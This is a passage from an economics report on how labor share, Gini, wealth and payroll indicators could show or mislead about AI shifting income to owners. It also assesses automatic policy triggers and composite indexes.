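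Denmark has better data for this question. Danish employers report each employee's pay and hours to the tax authority every month, and researchers can link those records to education, occupation and employer. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used these records to follow workers they had surveyed about AI use. In a 2025 version of their study, which covered about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, they found no significant effect on earnings or hours. In the 2026 version, according to Stanford's summary, they found the same decline among young workers as in the US, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI.

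This is probably the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the American pattern. If AI were the cause, firms that promote it should show a larger decline. But employees may use AI whether or not their firm encourages it. In the February 2026 speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr mentions evidence that some workers use AI tools without their manager's knowledge. Comparing firms would also miss effects that reach all of them, for example if employers everywhere hired fewer beginners because they expected AI to improve.

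US states keep records of each worker's quarterly pay for unemployment insurance, but most don't record occupation or hours. Linking these records to a survey of AI use would give a less complete picture than the Danish registers do. For now, the payroll data are good evidence that young Americans in exposed occupations have lost ground, but weaker evidence that AI is the main reason.

### Spending, profits and payrolls by industry

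Company spending is one of the fastest signs of the AI boom. The largest technology companies invested about $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, nearly twice as much as a year earlier, according to the Federal Reserve tables. Like share prices, this spending mostly reflects expectations. The total also includes projects unrelated to AI, and it leaves out some AI projects because companies increasingly lease data centers instead of building them.

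In industries that use AI, such as banking, insurance and software, rising profits and shrinking payrolls would be much better evidence that AI was replacing workers than high profits at chip makers are. Data on the labor share by industry come out too late to help, but faster data can be used instead. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes corporate profits by industry every quarter, and BLS publishes jobs, hours and hourly pay by industry every month.

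This comparison can fail if competition is strong. Suppose accounting firms use AI to do the same audits at half the price. Customers get the gains, and profits may not rise. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer the output of service industries from revenue, so falling prices can distort measured output too. The data could then show the accounting industry shrinking even though it did the same amount of work.

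Productivity data don't yet show a clear break. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, output per hour grew about 1.3 percentage points a quarter faster in highly exposed industries than in the least exposed ones, but the gap was wider, at 1.8 points, in early 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. Soto and colleagues would treat a widening gap as possible early evidence of AI, but caution that exposed industries may have had different trends anyway. They concluded in July 2026 that the US was in a phase of building AI infrastructure and that broad displacement of workers had not begun.

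### Trackers of the whole economy

Stanford also follows 12 indicators of "transformation", meaning explosive economic growth driven by AI. As of May 2026, it rated the evidence as absent for seven, mild for three and strong for two. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labor and capital can't explain, showed no break from recent levels. Information-processing equipment made up a growing share of all business equipment, which Stanford counted as mild evidence, although the share had only returned to its early-2000s level.

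The capital share was rated as strong evidence because it kept rising. That rating is hard to defend as a sign of AI, because a long-running trend would earn it whether or not AI contributed. The tracker is also designed to detect explosive growth, a very extreme outcome. AI could lower many people's pay without causing such growth, so the seven neutral indicators offer little reassurance about inequality.

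Household data would come next. *Economic Heterogeneity Indicators*, a regular report by Chakrabarti, Emanuel and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares inflation, earnings, employment, spending and wealth across groups of Americans. In data through April 2026, workers without a college degree earned more relative to graduates than in most of the previous six years. The pay gap would narrow in this way if AI were replacing well-paid office work. But the report groups people by traits such as education, race and age, not by AI exposure, so its data can't show whether AI narrowed the gap. Its wealth section ends in December 2025, four months before the rest, because it depends on the DFA. In his February speech, Barr saw little evidence that AI had meaningfully affected wage growth or how income gains were distributed.

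### The condition of official statistics

AI is arriving while the US statistical system is under strain. About 90 percent of households contacted for the Current Population Survey responded in the early 2010s, but fewer than 70 percent did by 2025. A drop in the response rate from 90 to 68 percent increases random error by about 15 percent. A worse problem is that people who stop answering may differ from those who continue, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that.

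The Census Bureau's main survey of business AI use, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, has a much lower response rate. It goes to about 200,000 firms every two weeks, and Goldschlag reports that 10 to 15 percent respond. If 20 percent of all firms used AI, and 18 percent of those answered the survey compared with 12 percent of the others, the overall response rate would be about 13 percent. Among the firms that responded, 27 percent would use AI, so the survey would overstate AI use by more than a third unless statisticians could correct for the difference in response rates.

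Changes to survey questions can also look like changes in the economy. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI to produce goods and services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. The share of firms reporting AI use jumped from 10 to 17 percent. It has kept rising since, reaching about 20 percent among the smallest firms and 38 percent among those with at least 250 employees by June 2026. Surveys of people give higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that about 41 percent of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work, compared with about 18 percent of firms at the end of the year. Both figures can be right because the business survey counts a firm of two people the same as a firm of 20,000.

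Politics has caused other interruptions. During the federal shutdown in the fall of 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collected no household survey data for October, so the US has no official unemployment rate for that month. BLS published third-quarter productivity data on January 8, 2026, 14 weeks after the quarter ended instead of the usual five. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of BLS after a weak jobs report and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. The dismissal could make people less willing to believe future BLS figures, even though it doesn't make any published figure wrong.

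Private data can fill some of the gaps, but a company can change its records or stop sharing them at any time. Official surveys are improving in some respects. The Annual Integrated Economic Survey, a new Census Bureau survey of businesses, is set to ask about AI spending in its 2025 wave, but as of mid-2026 only its 2023 results were available.

Asking firms what AI has done to their workforce is the simplest way to trace a change to AI. So far, more than 95 percent of firms in the Census Bureau's survey say that it has not affected their number of employees, and the rest are about evenly split between increases and decreases. Goldschlag expects these answers to become less reliable over time. A firm that has just bought an AI tool can compare this month with the last one, but after five years of reorganizing around AI, it may not know how many people it would have employed without AI.

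## Which indicators would mislead policymakers, and how can they be read together?

A policymaker watching for a shift of income from workers to owners can act on one that hasn't happened (a false alarm) or miss one that has (false reassurance).

The headline labor share is the measure most likely to cause a false alarm, because tariffs and faster depreciation lower it even if owners gain nothing. Reuters (2026) reported that when Barr cited its record low in November 2026, he also saw "relatively little displacement" of workers so far. Billionaire totals can cause false alarms because a few share prices or a change of method can move them a lot. Share prices can also cause them, because they reflect expected profits that may never arrive.

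The income Gini is the most likely to give false reassurance, because household income data leave out the profits companies keep and the gains on shares that owners haven't sold. The wage Gini can fall when AI takes over well-paid work, even while company owners collect the savings. Consumption can look steady for a year or more while people who have lost income borrow. None of these measures shows who owns companies, and US ownership is very concentrated. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the Gini for ownership of listed shares is above 0.9.

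Some measures can mislead in both directions. The labor share, for example, can rise just because top earners are paid more. Average pay can rise because low-paid workers lose their jobs. Suppose a firm has 50 junior workers on $50,000 and 50 senior workers on $100,000. If it replaces half the juniors with AI, average pay rises from $75,000 to about $83,000, though nobody got a raise.

### Reading the measures together

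Reading the wage Gini alongside the labor share can help show why wage inequality is falling. A falling wage Gini could mean that low-paid workers are catching up or that high-paid workers are losing ground. If employers were bidding up low pay, the labor share would probably hold steady or rise. If the labor share falls instead, losses at the top are more likely.

In the table, the net labor share leaves out production taxes as well as depreciation.

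| What the data show | Likely explanation | What to check next | Policy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net labor share falls, real wages rise | Workers gain, but owners gain faster | Pay growth by wage quartile | Should taxes rely more on capital income? |
| Net labor share falls, real wages fall | AI is replacing workers, or prices have outrun pay | Energy prices; hiring in exposed jobs | Do workers need temporary or lasting support? |
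| Labor share falls, wage Gini falls | AI is replacing well-paid work | Pay and hiring in well-paid exposed occupations | What will replace the income tax that high earners paid? |
| Headline labor share falls, net share doesn't | Tariffs rose, or equipment wears out faster | Customs duties; depreciation | Who bears the cost of the tariffs? |
| Top wealth share rises, profits are steady | Investors pay more for the same profits | Interest rates; share prices relative to profits | Should a tax depend on prices that may fall back? |
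| Top wealth share rises, profits rise, labor share falls | Owners receive more of current income | Profits and payrolls by industry | Is the remedy more competition or a higher profit tax? |
| Top wealth share rises, income Gini is steady | Owners keep their gains in companies or unsold shares | Retained earnings; share sales | Does the income tax reach these gains? |
| Labor share is steady, hiring of young workers falls | The affected group is too small to move the total | Payroll records by age and occupation | Who will train beginners? |

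A combination of indicators narrows the explanations but doesn't prove one. A higher minimum wage during an oil shock would lower both the wage Gini and the labor share, even without any effect from AI. In that case, pay in well-paid exposed occupations would be no weaker than elsewhere, so the third column helps distinguish it from an AI effect.

The US moved between rows during 2026. In the second quarter, prices rose faster than pay, which fits the second row. In the third quarter, pay rose faster than the prices businesses receive, but the gap was smaller than productivity growth, which is closer to the first row. A policymaker who responded to either quarter alone might have chosen the wrong remedy.

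The row with steady profits doesn't describe 2026. Corporate profits rose 22.8 percent in the four quarters to mid-2026, the fastest growth since late 2021, according to *U.S. GDP Growth in Q2 Unrevised in Second Estimate; Corporate Profits Surged* (Batten, 2026). Tariff refunds don't explain the jump. They come to about $166 billion, or 63 percent of 2025 customs receipts, according to *The Impact of Tariff Refunds on Business Activity* (Fuchs, Penciakova and Robatto, 2026), but BEA records the whole amount as a one-time capital transfer in the first quarter of 2026, so it is not part of profits from current production.

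### Policies that start automatically

Some proposals would let an indicator trigger a policy without a new vote. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of ideas the company calls early and exploratory, includes one. According to the company's summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, cash payments, training and wage insurance would expand when disruption from AI "exceeds defined thresholds", which the summary does not specify. Quartz reports that the extra support would end as labor market indicators recovered.

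Others besides OpenAI leave them open. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026), by the independent researcher Sivasathivel Kandasamy, argues that no governance framework defines how much job loss from AI would be too much. It also gives a reason to act early, citing evidence that displaced middle-skill workers had not regained their old earnings a decade later.

The best case for automatic triggers comes from unemployment insurance. In recessions, Congress usually extends benefits through special packages, so workers can't know in advance what they will get. The MIT economist Jonathan Gruber and his co-authors modeled extensions that start when the jobless rate rises significantly. They found that these would cost about the same as the packages Congress approved and give workers more certainty, according to MIT Economics' *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance*.

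This works partly because the trigger doesn't depend on why people lost their jobs. Someone who loses her job needs the money whether the reason was AI, a tariff or a recession. A false alarm also costs little, because only people without work collect benefits.

Universal payments would make false alarms far more expensive. In a comment published by Semafor, Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute estimates that $1,000 a month for every American would cost $3.7 trillion a year. At that rate, three months of payments triggered by mistake would cost more than $900 billion.

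Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who ran for Congress in 2026, has proposed an "AI Dividend" that would include direct payments to Americans. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, he names three possible triggers, each of which could occur without AI.

- **A sustained fall in labor force participation.** Suppose 80 of every 100 adults are under 65 and three quarters of them work or look for work, compared with a fifth of the other 20. Participation is 64 percent. If the population ages so that 78 are under 65 and 22 are older, it falls to 62.9 percent, although nobody's chance of working at a given age has changed. Counting only people aged 25 to 54 would avoid most of this problem.
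- **Wage compression in affected sectors.** The term usually means that pay gaps are narrowing, which also happens when low-paid workers catch up.
- **Fast AI-driven productivity growth without matching job growth.** In the second quarter of 2026, output grew 1.7 percent on 0.3 percent more hours, according to Fortune (2026). That looks like the start of such a pattern, but Daco thinks the productivity gains largely predate the AI boom. Somebody would have to decide how much of the growth AI caused.

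Bores's funding plan has a better automatic mechanism. Besides taxing AI use, he wants the government to hold warrants in leading AI companies, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price well above today's. If a share trades at $100, a warrant to buy it at $200 pays nothing unless the share passes $200, and pays $100 if it reaches $300. Share prices are a poor signal of what has happened to workers but a reasonable basis for revenue, because the government receives the money if it sells while the price is high.

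Bayraktar proposes a surcharge on large firms' unusually high profits from AI, with the money going to lower-wealth workers in exposed jobs. The surcharge would start or increase when his estimate of AI's net effect turned negative, or when signs such as a falling labor share pointed the same way. His central estimate is slightly negative, at −0.4 cents per dollar of AI profit, but his estimates range from −1.9 to +1.6 cents under different assumptions about pay. Even if AI profits reached 10 percent of GDP, the central estimate would mean a gap of only about 0.04 percent of GDP. A simple on-off rule would therefore start a new tax based on a number that could easily be positive. Bayraktar suggests varying the strength of the policy with the size of the estimate, which would reduce this problem.

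The right kind of support also depends on how long unemployment lasts. *Resilient by Design* proposes longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance if AI causes short spells of unemployment, and an income guarantee if it causes lasting, large-scale unemployment. No trigger can distinguish these cases in the first months, because a worker who will soon find a job and one who never will are both unemployed.

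Growiec and colleagues favor policies that don't need a threshold, such as a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income. In the five-household economy, a 10 percent tax on capital income of $100,000 would give each household $2,000 a year. If higher profits raised capital income to $140,000, each would get $2,800. A small measurement error would change the payment slightly instead of starting or stopping a program. However, the payment would not reflect gains that the tax misses, such as those on unsold shares.

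### How a tariff could set off a trigger

Suppose a law starts payments to workers when the headline labor share falls below 54 percent. Nonfarm businesses produce $24 trillion and pay workers $13 trillion, so the share is 54.2 percent.

Customs duties rose by $185 billion, from $79 billion in 2024 to $264 billion in 2025, according to the Tax Foundation. The second column adds the same amount to the value of output, assuming businesses pass all of it on in higher prices. In the third column, duties fall by $185 billion instead, while AI moves $100 billion from pay to profits.

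| Billions of dollars | Start | Tariffs rise | Tariffs fall and AI cuts pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of output | 24,000 | 24,185 | 23,815 |
| Production taxes | 2,000 | 2,185 | 1,815 |
| Workers' pay | 13,000 | 13,000 | 12,900 |
| Headline labor share | 54.2% | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| Labor share without production taxes | 59.1% | 59.1% | 58.6% |

The tariff increase starts the payments even though workers and owners earn the same as before. In the third column, workers lose the equivalent of 1.25 million jobs paying $80,000 a year, but the payments don't start. Removing production taxes from the measure fixes both errors.

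The result depends on who bears the tariff. If importers absorbed all of it, output would still be worth $24 trillion and the headline share would stay at 54.2 percent. The corrected share would rise to 59.6 percent because owners would lose money.

Refunding illegal tariffs wouldn't correct the misleadingly low 2025 labor share, because BEA treats the 2026 refunds as a separate transfer and leaves the duties in the 2025 accounts.

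Ordinary revisions could cause mistakes too. A trigger set at 53 percent would have started payments when BLS announced the record low for the second quarter, but the November data imply that they should never have begun. Requiring the share to stay below the threshold for a year would prevent most such mistakes, but it would delay help by a year when the shift was real.

### What a Gini-adjusted GDP index hides

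A composite index combines several measures into one. Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, proposes a Gini-adjusted index of GDP per person, meant as an early warning that regulators could calculate every year from public data. The index for year t is

GAGI = [(1 − G_t) × y_t / p_t] ÷ [(1 − G_2010) × y_2010 / p_2010]

where G is the income Gini, y is GDP per person in constant prices and p is the consumer price index. A value above 1 is supposed to mean that living standards, adjusted for inequality, have improved since 2010. Kandasamy uses 0.85 as an illustrative danger level and says that governments would have to choose their own.

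Multiplying average income by 1 minus the Gini gives the average income of the poorer of two households picked at random, if the same household can be picked twice. In the five-household economy, average income is $80,000 and the Gini is 0.37, so the result is $50,400.

Dividing by consumer prices is a mistake because GDP in constant prices is already adjusted for inflation. Suppose all prices rise by 2 percent a year while real GDP per person and the Gini stay the same. Nobody is worse off, but after nine years the index is 1/1.02⁹, or 0.84, which is below the danger level.

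Kandasamy replies that the two price indexes cover different goods, and that consumer prices can rise faster than the prices of what a country produces. This happened during the energy shock of 2021–23. But correcting for it means dividing by the ratio of the two indexes, and that ratio doesn't change if both rise by 2 percent. Dividing nominal GDP per person by consumer prices would do the same. Kandasamy lists this as a check he has yet to run, and expects it to make little difference compared with changes in inequality.

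His own US figures suggest the opposite. The Gini rose from 40.0 to 41.8 percent, which lowers the index by 3 percent, as much as a year and a half of 2 percent inflation does. Consumer prices rose by 24.6 percent between January 2019 and March 2026, which lowers the index by about 20 percent. His main finding is that GDP has outpaced the index in every G7 country and that the gap has widened since 2022. In the United States, at least, most of that gap comes from counting inflation twice.

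A version without this mistake would still hide a lot. The report's three scenarios for the five-household economy show how.

| | Higher profits | Lower top wages | One larger fortune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected index (start = 1) | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Labor share (start = 75%) | 68% | 68% | 75% |
| E's share of wealth (start = 75%) | 75% | 75% | 81% |

When profits rise, the index improves by 5 percent even though the two poorest households gain nothing, because growth in the average outweighs the rise in the Gini. The other two changes don't affect the index.

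Real data would make the index even more reassuring. If AI raised GDP per person by 5 percent and companies kept all of the gain, a Gini based on household data wouldn't change, and the index would rise by 5 percent even though households received none of the gain.

### One number or a small panel?

The strongest argument for a single headline number is accountability. Officials who can choose among eight series can usually find one that supports what they already wanted to do. A number fixed in advance makes that harder, and voters can see whether it has crossed the threshold. Kandasamy compares his index to the inflation and unemployment rates that central banks follow. A law that starts payments automatically also needs a precise rule, because "the data look worrying" is too vague to apply.

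But choosing an indicator also means choosing a goal. Jackson and Kanik study a tax on the people who build AI that supports the workers AI can replace. They find that the tax must rise and later fall to keep those workers' consumption at its pre-AI level, but must keep rising to maintain those workers' share of GDP. The table shows why, using invented wages in thousands of dollars for an economy with one worker of each kind.

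| | Before AI | Early AI | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the worker AI can replace | 50 | 40 | 35 |
| Wage of the AI builder | 100 | 150 | 400 |
| Tax on the builder that keeps the other worker's income at 50 | 0% | 7% | 4% |
| Tax on the builder that keeps the other worker's share at one third | 0% | 16% | 28% |

A government that looked only at real wages would cut the tax as AI advanced, while one that looked only at income shares would raise it, and better statistics can't settle which policy is right.

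A small panel of imperfect measures can make fewer errors than a single measure. Suppose five measures make independent errors, and each has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year and a 60 percent chance of catching a real shift.

| Rule for acting | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a real shift |
|---|---|---|
| One measure crosses its threshold | 10% | 60% |
| Any of the five does | 41% | 99% |
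| At least three of the five do | 1% | 68% |

Requiring three of the five measures to cross their thresholds produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed changes than relying on a single measure. It also addresses the objection about accountability, if the government publishes the measures and their thresholds beforehand.

In practice the advantage would be smaller, because the errors are correlated. An oil shock lowers both the labor share and real wages, and a stock market boom raises both top wealth shares and billionaire totals. The five measures should therefore come from sources as different as possible. A reasonable panel would be the net labor share, real pay growth in the lower half of the wage distribution, hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI, profits in the industries that use AI, and the top 1 percent's share of wealth.

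The jobless rate alone is enough to trigger unemployment benefits, because it measures the problem that the benefits address. The case for automatically triggering a new tax on AI profits is much weaker, because the trigger would need evidence both that owners are gaining and that AI is the reason. The panel could instead require Congress to vote when three measures cross their thresholds, so that people who can weigh the evidence would judge the cause.
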